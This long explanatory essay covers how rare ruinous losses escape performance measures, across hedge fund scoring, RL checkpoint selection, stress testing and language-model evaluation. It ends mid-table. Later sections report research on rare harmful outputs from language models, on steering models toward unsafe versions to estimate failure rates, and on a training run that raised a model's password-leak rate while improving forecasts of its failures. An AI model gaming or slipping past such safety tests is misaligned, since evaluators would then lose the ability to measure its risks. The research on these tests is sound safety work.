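The Sharpe ratio counts unusually good results as risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year, and who buys those and bets against the others. Using American data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy earned an average of 64% a year and never lost money in any industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 with money spread equally over ten industries, and below 3 in several of them, because some years were much better than others. If the analyst could throw away every gain above that of the worst year, the ratio would be infinite.

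A real manager can sell the best outcomes instead of throwing them away. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which payoff has the highest possible Sharpe ratio when a manager can trade options freely but can't predict anything. In each possible state of the market, its return above the safe rate is

*a* + *c*(1 − *q*/*p*),

where *a* is the average excess return, *c* is a positive constant, *p* is the state's true probability, and *q* is the probability implied by market prices.

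Investors pay extra for protection against crashes, so *q* is larger than *p* in a crash and smaller in a boom. The ratio *q*/*p* can't fall below zero, so the payoff can't exceed *a* + *c*, however high the market rises. In the standard model of share prices, *q*/*p* grows without limit as the crash gets worse, and so does the loss. The payoff that maximizes the Sharpe ratio therefore has a cut-off right tail and a fat left one. The shape of the left tail depends on the model, and in one alternative model the loss is limited.

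For an index that earns about 10 percentage points a year more than the safe rate with 15% volatility, this payoff raises the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.63 to 0.75. Its average return is the same as the index's, but its skewness is −2.7, compared with the index's +0.5. A manager can reach a ratio of 0.74 by holding the index and selling just one kind of put and one kind of call.

These are true Sharpe ratios, with the crashes included, and the improvement is modest. With monthly instead of yearly returns, it is only about 1%. A record with no crashes raises the measured Sharpe ratio far more, because the manager has collected the premiums and not yet paid out.

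Goetzmann and colleagues mention Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. According to a newspaper account they quote, the fund apparently sold puts on American stock indices, and its manager said it could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

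The lower confidence bound has the same weakness, since it is also calculated from an average and a standard deviation. It is useful when candidates have records of different lengths, because it deducts more from a short record, where a high average is more likely to be luck. But the deduction depends on the variation already in the record, and the ruinous fund's record has none, so its deduction is zero.

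### What the manipulation-proof measure can prevent

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), by the same researchers, proposes a replacement score that resembles an average of the investor's utility over the fund's history. To calculate it, an investor divides each period's growth by that of the safe asset, raises the ratio to the power 1 − *ρ*, takes the average, and converts it back into a yearly return. The score is the guaranteed extra return over the safe rate that the investor would consider as good as the fund's actual returns.

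With *ρ* set to 3, the power is −2. A month with a 50% loss then contributes 4 to the average, compared with about 1 for an ordinary month. A 90% loss contributes 100, and a total loss contributes infinity. If the ruinous fund's rare loss were 50% instead of 100%, its true mean would be 0.49% a month, practically the same as the honest fund's, but its manipulation-proof score would be −6.3% a year, compared with +5.3% for the honest fund.

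Rácz (2019) explains in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* how each feature of the formula blocks a way of cheating. The score rises with every return, so a manager can't improve it by giving up good outcomes, as they could with a Sharpe ratio. It rises more slowly as returns increase, so borrowing more to magnify the same bets doesn't automatically help. It also treats each period separately, which stops a manager from protecting a lucky start by moving everything into cash, or from gambling after a bad start to repair the overall ratio.

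"Manipulation-proof" means that a manager without special information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, but the score can still be wrong for a particular record. A manager who sells crash insurance gets a higher score in most short records and a terrible one in a few. Over 36 months without a crash, the ruinous fund's score is more than twice the honest fund's.

The penalty can also be small for tails that are visible but moderate. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculated it for a range of skewed distributions. With *ρ* at 3 and monthly volatility of 6%, the measure deducts about 0.54 percentage points a month for ordinary volatility. Lowering the fund's skewness by one unit increases that deduction by only 3%, or less than 0.02 points. The penalty grows quickly with volatility and with *ρ*, so an investor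 who wants the measure to penalize tail risk may need a *ρ* above the usual range. The fund rating company Morningstar uses a very similar formula with *ρ* at 3.

Researchers have also used the measure to look for suspicious records. The *doubt ratio* estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to find the fund unattractive. It is roughly 2*m*/*s*² + 1, where *m* here is the average excess return. Rácz reports that a 2010 study by Brown and others found ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and that other statistical tests for manipulation also flagged about 80% of those 34.

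The ruinous fund's clean record has an infinite doubt ratio, so an investor who checked would become suspicious. But if its ordinary months averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 2%, its ratio would be about 50, compared with about 25 for an honest fund, and neither is near 150. The doubt ratio can detect records that are too smooth, but a fund with ordinary ups and downs can still have a hidden ruin tail.

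### Have downside measures predicted hedge fund returns?

Real records usually include some bad months, which give downside measures more data on losses. In *Downside risk and hedge fund returns*, Argyropoulos, Panopoulou and Vrontos tested five of these measures on 5,324 hedge funds, most of which had stopped reporting. From 1999 to 2014, they repeatedly sorted the funds into ten groups by downside risk over the previous 36 months, then tracked each group's returns.

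On all five measures, the riskiest group later earned more than the safest, by 0.37 to 0.55 percentage points a month. The paper describes all five differences as significant, but its results show that only two were. The gaps for VaR and for expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) could easily have been chance. Separate regressions gave stronger support for a link between downside risk and later returns, although it weakened for some measures after the researchers allowed for other causes.

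The extra return came when the American stock market was above its recent average. The funds with the worst VaR then beat the safest group by 0.55 points a month, compared with practically zero when the market was below that average. The premium was also larger among funds that were still reporting at the end (0.59 points) than among those that had stopped (0.17 points). Survivorship bias would produce this gap, and missing final losses could make even the smaller figure too high.

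An investor who chose the funds with the least downside risk would therefore have given up some return in good markets, but might have gained safety in exchange. The same study simulated an investor with $100 million who picked 30 funds at a time. Choosing by recent return earned 1.08% a month, with a worst fall of 36% from peak to trough. Choosing by return divided by VaR earned 0.47% a month, with a worst fall of 10%. Choosing by Sharpe ratio earned 0.56% a month, with a worst fall of 9%.

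These results are good evidence that risk-adjusted scores can pick calmer funds, even over a period that includes the 2008 crisis. The scores may also give some warning of failure. Argyropoulos and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which funds' VaR rose before they stopped reporting, and a 2010 study in which expected shortfall and similar measures predicted failure better than standard deviation did.

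Such a warning is possible only if a fund deteriorates before it collapses. The scores also depend on very few months. The worst 5% of a 36-month record is less than two months, so a fund's expected shortfall depends almost entirely on its two worst results. If both were ordinary bad months, the expected shortfall contains no information about a loss ten times as large.

### The worst episode of a policy

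A developer can apply the same idea to checkpoints by keeping the one whose worst test episode scores highest. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TD7, a training algorithm for simulated robots that does this. TD7 holds each policy fixed for up to 20 episodes and records its lowest score. If that score is higher than the saved checkpoint's lowest, the new policy replaces the checkpoint. The test ends as soon as one episode scores below the saved minimum, so the algorithm wastes little time on poor policies. Early in training, it tests each policy for only one episode, because long tests slow down learning.

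The researchers chose the minimum to penalize unstable policies without running many tests, and it didn't lower average performance. After five million training steps on the simulated ant, for example, the minimum rule gave an average score of 10,133, and the same test with a mean gave 9,614. That difference and those on the other four tasks were within the range of chance. But the researchers compared the rules only by average score, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the minimum led to fewer rare failures.

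The minimum over *k* episodes includes a failure with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, where *q* is the policy's failure rate.

| Failure rate | 5 episodes | 20 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

With 20 episodes, the minimum will usually reveal a policy that fails one time in ten, but it has a 98% chance of missing one that fails one time in a thousand. The minimum is also the sample 5% CVaR here, because the worst 5% of 20 episodes is a single episode.

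The minimum does respond more strongly than the average to an observed failure. In the cliff-walking example, the edge route scores −13, or −113 in the 5% of episodes with a fall, and the safe route always scores −17. With 20 test episodes, both the average and the minimum wrongly rank the edge route higher 36% of the time, when no falls occur. A single fall reverses both rankings. With 100 episodes, the average is still wrong 26% of the time, since up to three falls leave the edge route ahead, while the minimum is wrong only 0.6% of the time.

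The minimum is too severe a score when the risk is worth taking. If the walker fell in only 1% of episodes, the edge route would have the better true average, −14 against −17, but selecting by the minimum over 100 episodes would reject it 63% of the time. More episodes can also only lower the minimum, so a developer has to test every candidate the same number of times.

An earlier method, *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019), responds to failures in almost the opposite way and is designed to undo harmful training updates. It alternates 30 training episodes with 20 test episodes, then compares each of the 20 new test scores with each of the 20 from an earlier checkpoint. If the new policy did better in fewer than 10% of these 400 pairs for any earlier checkpoint, training returns to the checkpoint that beat the current policy most clearly.

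Ctrl-Z improved results with an unstable training algorithm on five of six tasks and made no difference to a more stable one. But it uses only the order of the scores, which the researchers considered an advantage because outliers can't distort it. Suppose a new policy slightly beats the old one in 19 episodes and fails disastrously in the 20th. It wins 95% of the pairs, whether it loses ten points in that failure or a million. If it did slightly better whenever it didn't fail, the method would reject it only if it failed in at least 19 of the 20 episodes. A rank test like this is suitable for detecting a collapse in training but not rare ruin.

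### The cost of learning about the tail

Finding a policy whose CVaR is close to the best possible can take a lot of data, because only the worst share *α* of outcomes counts and most of the data contributes little. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies a version of this problem that applies CVaR at every step of a task. Intuitively, this version needs about 1/*α* times as much data as maximizing the average, and the paper proves that for small *α* some tasks unavoidably require a large amount.

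For this version, the best guarantees in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) require an amount of data that grows with 1/*α*². Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% therefore multiplies the required data by 25. These guarantees cover the hardest cases, so an ordinary task may need much less.

A smoother score doesn't avoid the problem. The *entropic* criterion gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes instead of applying a cutoff at a fixed share of outcomes. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) finds that the data needed to identify the best policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, and attributes this to the criterion's focus on rare events.

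Testers can reduce the number of samples they need by choosing which situations to sample. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a policy reaches two situations equally often, with the same average reward and the same variance in both. Only one of them can lead to a total score bad enough to count toward the CVaR, so extra samples there improve the estimate more. Testers need a simulator, or some other way to place the policy directly in a chosen situation. They also need some evidence about which situations are dangerous, which ordinary runs may not have provided.

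### What helps when the record contains no loss

Changing the scoring formula can't add a loss to a record that lacks one. Even methods that extrapolate from the largest observed losses need some informative losses to start from. The chooser therefore has to go beyond the record, most simply by assuming that the loss may exist.

Foster, Stine and Young (2011) built a test of skill on that assumption in *A Markov Test for Alpha*. The test removes the part of a fund's returns that comes from the market and compounds the rest. As in Foster and Young's result on faked records, a manager without skill has at most a 1/*V* chance of turning $1 into *V* dollars, whatever the hidden tail. After 36 clean months, the ruinous fund has turned $1 into $1.43, and a manager without skill has up to a 70% chance of doing the same.

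An honest fund grows even more slowly, but the test lets the tester calculate how it would have done with borrowed money, after paying for insurance against losing more than all its capital. If the honest fund's returns are what remains after removing the market's returns, borrowing at the best rate would typically let it pass the test at the 5% level in roughly eight years, ignoring the cost of insurance. Borrowing wouldn't help the ruinous fund, because fairly priced insurance would use up all the extra gains, so that fund would still need 302 clean months.

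Finding someone to price that insurance is difficult. Options exist for shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Foster and colleagues' example, but not for most hedge funds. Even Berkshire's excellent record is unconvincing if an investor picked it as the best of 500 stocks, because correcting for that choice raises the probability of a false positive from about 0.1% to 47.5%.

An investor can also limit the loss in advance. If 80% of a portfolio is in safe assets, the rest can lose at most 20% of the total, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* notes that this holds under any model of returns. Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, build whole portfolios this way. They set limits on the left tail and assume as little as possible about everything else, which leads to a "barbell" of very safe and very uncertain investments.

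A cap on losses makes even a short record easier to interpret. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a simple inequality: if no loss can exceed *L*, and the chance of any loss is at most *δ*, then the average loss in the worst share *α* of outcomes is at most *Lδ*/*α*. After 36 clean months, *δ* could be as high as 8% by the rule of three. With *α* at 5%, the bound is 1.6*L*, so the record adds nothing to the cap itself. After 302 clean months, *δ* is at most about 1% and the bound falls to 0.2*L*, which is a 20% loss if the fund can lose everything and a 4% loss if the investor has capped losses at 20%.

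The cap has to hold over the whole period that matters. An investor who restores the risky share to 20% after each disaster would have 64% of the original money left after two. A cap also doesn't make a losing strategy profitable, though it does let the investor survive long enough to learn whether the strategy loses money.

When the chooser can see how a candidate operates, it makes sense to penalize exposure to ruin instead of waiting for ruin to happen. Anyone who knows that the ruinous fund could lose everything can subtract an allowance for that risk from its 1% a month. The allowance can be rough, because the honest fund ranks higher whenever the assumed monthly chance of ruin exceeds about 0.5%. In cliff walking, a tester could penalize each step beside the cliff, which would identify the edge route in its first episode, before any fall.

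But a penalty like this applies only to the exposures someone thought to count. Lo's hypothetical fund, which reproduced the sale of puts by trading shares, would pass a check for options. A penalty that is too high would also exclude insurers who charge enough for their risk.

Finally, a chooser can use the failures of similar candidates. About three of the ten ruinous funds in the pool close within 36 months, and in that time the ten operate for a total of about 304 fund-months. An investor who recognized all ten as the same kind of fund would estimate a 1% monthly chance of ruin and could apply it to the seven with clean records. The estimated return of those seven would then fall from 1% a month to about zero, which is correct.

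This works only if the data still include the closed funds. Three failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% range of about 0.2% to 2.9% a month. Like any estimate from pooled records, it also assumes that the funds fail independently.

With trained policies, a developer can similarly combine the failures of checkpoints from the same training run. That gives a better idea of how often this kind of training produces dangerous policies, but not necessarily of how dangerous the chosen one is. In the Pong experiment, the danger varied enormously within a single run, so an estimate based on all the checkpoints could be far too high or far too low for the chosen one.

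## Can stress tests find a loss that the record does not contain?

Instead of waiting for a rare loss, a tester can run a *stress test*, which puts a candidate in the conditions most likely to ruin it or calculates what would happen to it there. For example, a robot's developer can start every test from an awkward pose, and an investor can calculate what a fund would lose if share prices fell by a fifth. A stress test can reveal a loss that has never happened, but the tester first needs some idea of which conditions are dangerous.

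### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got that idea from the agent's own training. An agent that almost never fails at the end of training failed much more often earlier on, and the training data include the situations in which it did. Without running new episodes, the researchers used these data to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The network also took into account how far training had progressed and how much random noise there was in the agent's actions, so that it could allow for the agent's improvement.

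They tried the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a car around a random track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it keeps a humanoid standing from a random starting pose and fails if the humanoid falls. The typical humanoid agent had trained for almost 300,000 episodes and fell once in 110,000. By the rule of three, someone testing it on random poses would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than it took to train the agent.

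The guided search draws 10,000 poses, picks the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and runs the agent only from that pose. It repeats this until the agent falls. The typical search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Including the time to train the predictor, it took a little over an hour instead of about three days. On the driving task, the search took about five episodes instead of 1,000.

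A simpler method is to test the agent again from the poses that caused falls during training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for the typical humanoid agent, and it found none for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the poses it practiced and still fall from others. Similarly, a bank that tests itself only against its last crisis could pass and still be vulnerable to a different one.

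### Turning a search into a failure rate

The guided search runs only the worst of every 10,000 poses, so a fall within 33 episodes doesn't mean the agent falls 3% of the time in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, the tester can use *importance sampling*, which tests dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then gives those results less weight. Each result's weight is the situation's share of ordinary use divided by its share of the test.

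Suppose 1% of a robot's starting poses are awkward, and the robot falls from 1% of those and practically never from the rest. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random episodes have a 90% chance of containing no fall. If the tester draws half of the 1,000 episodes from awkward poses, about five of them will end in a fall. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each fall by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated rate is then 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

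Uesato and colleagues use the predictor to set the shares. The computer draws a pose at random and tests it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. It therefore tests 10% of poses with a predicted chance of 1%, and 0.1% of poses with a predicted chance of one in a million. If those were the predictions for the robot's awkward and ordinary poses, about half of the tested poses would be awkward, as in the example. They prove that the square root gives the smallest random error when the predictions are accurate.

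The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are wrong, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being in the test. But it can still be too low most of the time, as we saw with clean records. Suppose the robot also falls from ordinary poses once in 10,000 tries, which the predictor has missed. The true failure rate is now about 2 in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 ordinary episodes in the test ends in a fall, in which case the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000. If one does, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000.

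The researchers checked the real predictor's estimates against failure rates measured over millions of random episodes. On the humanoid task, guided testing needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. On the driving task, guided testing needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. These results are good evidence that the predictor did not overlook an important kind of failure, because that would have made the estimates much more erratic.

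### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues also used guided testing to choose among 50 humanoid checkpoints, taken at even intervals after the early stage of training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a developer relying on that test would have had no basis for choosing among those 36, even after 500,000 episodes. Guided testing soon exposed the weak checkpoints and selected one that would run more than three times as long before a fall.

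The developer couldn't have solved the problem by keeping the last checkpoint, because robustness rose and fell during training. The experiment shows that a large set of checkpoints with clean records can include some that are much more dangerous than others, and that a better test can find them. It doesn't show whether the riskier checkpoints had higher average scores, because the researchers compared only failure rates.

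The method assumes that strong and weak agents fail in related ways. It works best if some poses are harder than others and training reduces the chance of a fall from all of them by the same factor. The predictor can then overestimate the danger of every pose, as long as it gets their relative danger right. If training had eliminated the old kinds of fall but introduced a new one, the predictor would direct testing to the wrong poses. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

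### Unsafe versions of a language model

Language models also have rare failures, partly because they choose their words with some randomness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 random responses per request. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 10,000 it gave them to more, 74% against 64%.

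To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for a paraphrase.

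An unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model trained to write secure code. They measured how that training had changed the model's word probabilities, then shifted the probabilities back past their original values until insecure code became common. For one task, the altered model wrote none of the insecure programs found in the trained model's sample. Weighting the altered model's failures to estimate the trained model's failure rate gave estimates below 2% of the true rate, which was 1.2 in 10,000.

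Reichherzer and colleagues got better results on such tasks by extrapolating. As they moved the model back toward its secure version, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a nearly straight line, so they could extend the line to rates too low to measure without a great many samples. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the true rate, and the worst was about eight times too low. An earlier version of the method, in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, fitted the line to several measurements instead of one.

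Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using the unsafe version, and keep shifting effort toward half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. This removes the mismatch between the two models, but the tester still needs a signal for identifying such answers.

### Extrapolating from near misses

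A tester who has seen no failures may still have seen near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast the worst case among many more requests than they test. For each request in a small test set, they measure the probability *p* that the model behaves badly and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, fit a straight line to these points, and extend it to rarer requests.

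Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a *p* of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1 in 10,000. On this scale, each tenfold increase in rarity reduces −log *p* by a third. The forecast *p* is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The method draws on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under fairly general conditions, the tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes, and the straight line corresponds to one of them.

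Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler approach that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

These forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the common ones have none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no traps, while 1,920 later layouts have a 94% chance of including some. The agent's results on layouts without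 traps may carry no information about how it handles traps, in which case no method of extrapolation could help.

The problem also arises with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Extrapolation is even harder for the ruinous fund described earlier, which gains exactly 1% every month until it loses everything. Its returns contain no near misses. An investor would need to measure danger another way, such as by how close the market came to the level at which the fund's options would have ruined it, and that requires knowing what the fund owns.

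### Testing what a fund owns

An investor who knows a fund's holdings can calculate its loss in a crash that hasn't happened. Before Lo's hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, reported any returns, anyone who saw its first trade could have calculated how far the index had to fall to ruin it.

The investor can also estimate the probability of the crash from a much longer record than the fund's own. A fund with a three-year history may trade in a market with a hundred years of prices. If market falls of that size have been common enough to estimate their frequency, the investor can use that frequency and the calculated loss to correct the fund's average return.

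A test of current holdings can still miss a danger that comes from how the manager trades. Lo's other invented fund mimicked selling options by buying more shares as their price fell. Applying a crash to the shares it held on one day would badly understate the loss, so the tester would also need to know the trading rule.

Testers can also work backward from the fund's ruin to find what would cause it, which is called a *reverse stress test*. Of Jurek and Stafford's four put-selling strategies, the one that looked safest by the usual measures would be ruined by a smaller market fall than any of the others.

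### Why banks' stress tests failed in 2008

Banks were running stress tests before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, but the tests didn't prepare them for it. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave three reasons in his speech *Why banks failed the stress test* (February 2009).

One reason the stress tests failed was that people had forgotten how bad things could get. Banks and regulators based their scenarios on an unusually calm period. British regulators required banks to simulate a downturn of the kind that comes once in 25 years. The worst annual change in economic output in the 25 years before the crisis was −1.4%, but the typical once-in-25-years figure in data going back to 1857 was −3.8%. Haldane also calculates that someone who sold insurance in June 2007 against a 40% fall in British shares over five years would have had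 to pay about 60 times the premium to get out of the position at the time of the speech.

Each bank also tested itself in isolation, although the banks' failures were connected. When Haldane recalculated the risk to major British banks assuming that other banks were in trouble too, the typical estimate rose by about 40%. A bank couldn't easily have done this itself, because it didn't know what its trading partners owed to others.

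Haldane's third explanation is that nobody inside a bank had a reason to run a severe test. Some years before the crisis, officials asked a group of banks why their scenarios were so mild. One banker answered that in a severe shock, the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. When officials later asked banks to run a common severe scenario, some replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk, and called the practice "regulatory camouflage".

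The speech recommends that authorities set the scenarios, that all banks test against them regularly, and that the calculations include how each bank's reactions would hurt other banks. It also calls for banks to publish the results and use them to decide how much capital to hold.

### Official tests since the crisis

The American test now follows some of this advice. The Federal Reserve (2026) sets a scenario and uses its own models and data from each large bank to project how the bank would fare. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed a deep global recession with heavy stress in property and corporate debt, according to Retail Banker International (2026). The results normally help determine how much capital each bank must hold, but the Federal Reserve put off updating the requirements until 2027 so that it could revise its models first.

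Having someone other than the banks run the stress tests reduces the incentive problem that Haldane described, but the problem persisted where banks still ran their own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, warned that banks had less reason to make their own tests severe when those tests were used to assess their capital, as risk.net reports in *Exclude internal stress tests from CCAR, says US auditor*. The GAO also criticized the Federal Reserve for not analyzing its own severe scenarios enough, according to ABA Banking Journal (2016).

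Official stress test results still depend on the scenario. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that projected capital had risen partly because the new scenario had higher interest rates, which raised the banks' projected income. A bank could therefore do better than the year before without becoming safer.

There is also a dispute over how much banks should know about the test. Industry groups including SIFMA (2026) argue that the law requires the Federal Reserve to disclose its models and scenarios because the test leads to binding capital requirements. Officials told the GAO (2024) that they try to balance transparency against risks to the test's effectiveness. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve invited public comment on its models in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), and it was still reviewing the comments in June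 2026. Disclosure helps outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also helps banks move their risks to areas the test doesn't cover.

### How selection can defeat a stress test

Suppose that in the pool of 100 funds, a market crash would ruin eight of the ten ruinous funds and a sudden loss of credit would ruin the other two. If an investor rejects every fund that fails a crash test, waits 36 months, and then keeps the funds that averaged at least 1%, about 1.4 ruinous funds and six honest ones remain. The ruinous share is 19%, compared with 54% without the test.

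Now suppose six of the eight managers learn about the test and switch to strategies that a crash wouldn't hurt but a loss of credit would. They keep the same returns and the same 1% monthly chance of ruin. The ruinous share rises to 48%, so the test has lost most of its value. The investor may be worse off than before if the funds seem safe because they passed the test and the investor puts more money into them.

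Training can exploit a test even when no one intends it. Schwarzer and Niekum took a language model told to keep a password secret and trained it so that forecasts of its worst failures would be more accurate. In an early version of the training, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers changed the training to prevent this, and they recommend checking a trained model with measurements not used in the training.

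A simulator can also leave out a hazard, and then no amount of searching in it will find the resulting failures. Suppose guided testing correctly estimates that a robot falls once in a million episodes in a simulator with only dry floors. If 1% of real floors are wet and the robot falls on 1% of those, its real failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good candidate because a search found some way to make it fail. Almost any fund would fail if markets fell far enough. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for the worst possible request can turn up failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for any search to rule out catastrophic behavior. It favors methods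 that estimate the probability of a failure without needing to find an example.

### When a pass is good evidence

Suppose the robot from the weighting example completes all 1,000 guided episodes without a fall. By the rule of three, the 500 episodes from awkward poses put an upper bound of 0.6% on its chance of falling from such a pose. Awkward poses make up only 1% of ordinary use, so they can cause a fall in at most 0.006% of ordinary episodes. Random testing would need 50,000 episodes without a fall to establish the same bound.

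But the other 500 episodes are also consistent with a chance of falling as high as 0.6% from ordinary poses, which are 99% of use. A tester who knew nothing else would have learned more from 1,000 random episodes, which would have put an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall rate. The guided test is far more informative only if the tester has good reason to think that ordinary poses are safe. That reason might come from the robot's design, from many earlier episodes, or from a predictor that has proved accurate on similar robots.

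One way to check a stress test is to try it on candidates already known to be dangerous. A developer can run it on earlier checkpoints with measured failure rates, as Uesato and colleagues did. An investor can apply it to the past holdings of funds that later collapsed. In the pool of 100 funds, about three ruinous funds close in the first 36 months. Catching all three would be encouraging but weak evidence, because a test that catches only 37% of ruinous funds would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

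Passing a stress test therefore justifies the most confidence in a policy tested in a realistic simulator, where the developer can run thousands of episodes, compare the estimates with measured failures, and keep some tests out of training. It justifies much less confidence in a fund, unless the investor can see the holdings, knows how the manager would trade in a crisis, and chooses scenarios the manager couldn't prepare for.

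## Do longer pay horizons, clawbacks and disclosure remove the incentive?

A manager has less reason to hide a risk of ruin if the ruin would also cost the manager money. Reforms meant to achieve this include paying bonuses later, taking them back after losses, and making managers invest alongside their clients. Foster and Young argue that such reforms must both align managers' interests with those of investors and keep out managers who have no skill. They conclude that the usual reforms partly align interests but don't keep out unskilled managers.

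### Deferring the bonus

The investment bank Morgan Stanley wrote off $9.4 billion in the last quarter of 2007 and still raised its bonus pool by 18%, on the grounds that many employees had had an excellent year. Rajan (2008), in *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed*, used the case to argue that yearly bonuses reward people for taking hidden tail risks. For example, top-rated slices of bundled debt returned 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more than corporate bonds with the same rating. The extra return compensated for a small chance of default, but an investor who knew only the rating would have attributed it to the manager's skill. Rajan proposed that employers hold a large part of managers' pay in escrow, where the managers can't reach it, until long after the trades.

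Young (2008) replied in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* that the wait for pay would have to be impractically long. Young's example is a manager who uses options to beat the S&P 500 by 5% a year, with a 5% chance each year of losing everything. The manager receives 20% of the cumulative excess return after ten years if the fund survives. The fund has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving, in which case it would be worth over 60% more than an ordinary index fund.

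Foster and Young test a similar contract, which pays the manager once, after ten years. The fee is 20% of the fund's earnings above its benchmark, which doubles over the period. Suppose the fund starts with $100 million. A skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3% every year ends with about $269 million, compared with $200 million for the benchmark, and receives $13.8 million. A manager without skill can imitate these returns by selling insurance against a rare event, and has a 74% chance of lasting ten years without a crash. The imitator's expected fee is therefore $10.2 million.

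If the contract paid the 20% fee every year, the imitator would keep the fees from before a crash and could expect about 83% of what the skilled manager earned. Waiting ten years to pay the fee lowers that to 74%. Waiting 25 years would lower it to 48%, and getting it below 5% would take 102 years. Deferral works even less well when new investors can join, because a manager who fakes a higher return may attract more of them and so earn a larger fee in the end.

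### Clawbacks and penalties

A clawback that recovers every past fee after a loss has much the same effect as paying nothing until the end. The imitator still has a 74% chance of keeping the money and otherwise ends up with nothing, which is no worse than never having opened the fund. The imitator would expect a loss only if the contract also put at risk money they owned beforehand.

Suppose each manager must put down a deposit, which earns the benchmark return for ten years and goes to the investors if the fund crashes. The table shows what each manager gains by taking the job rather than staying out of the business.

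| Deposit | Skilled manager's gain | Imitator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.8 million | $10.2 million |
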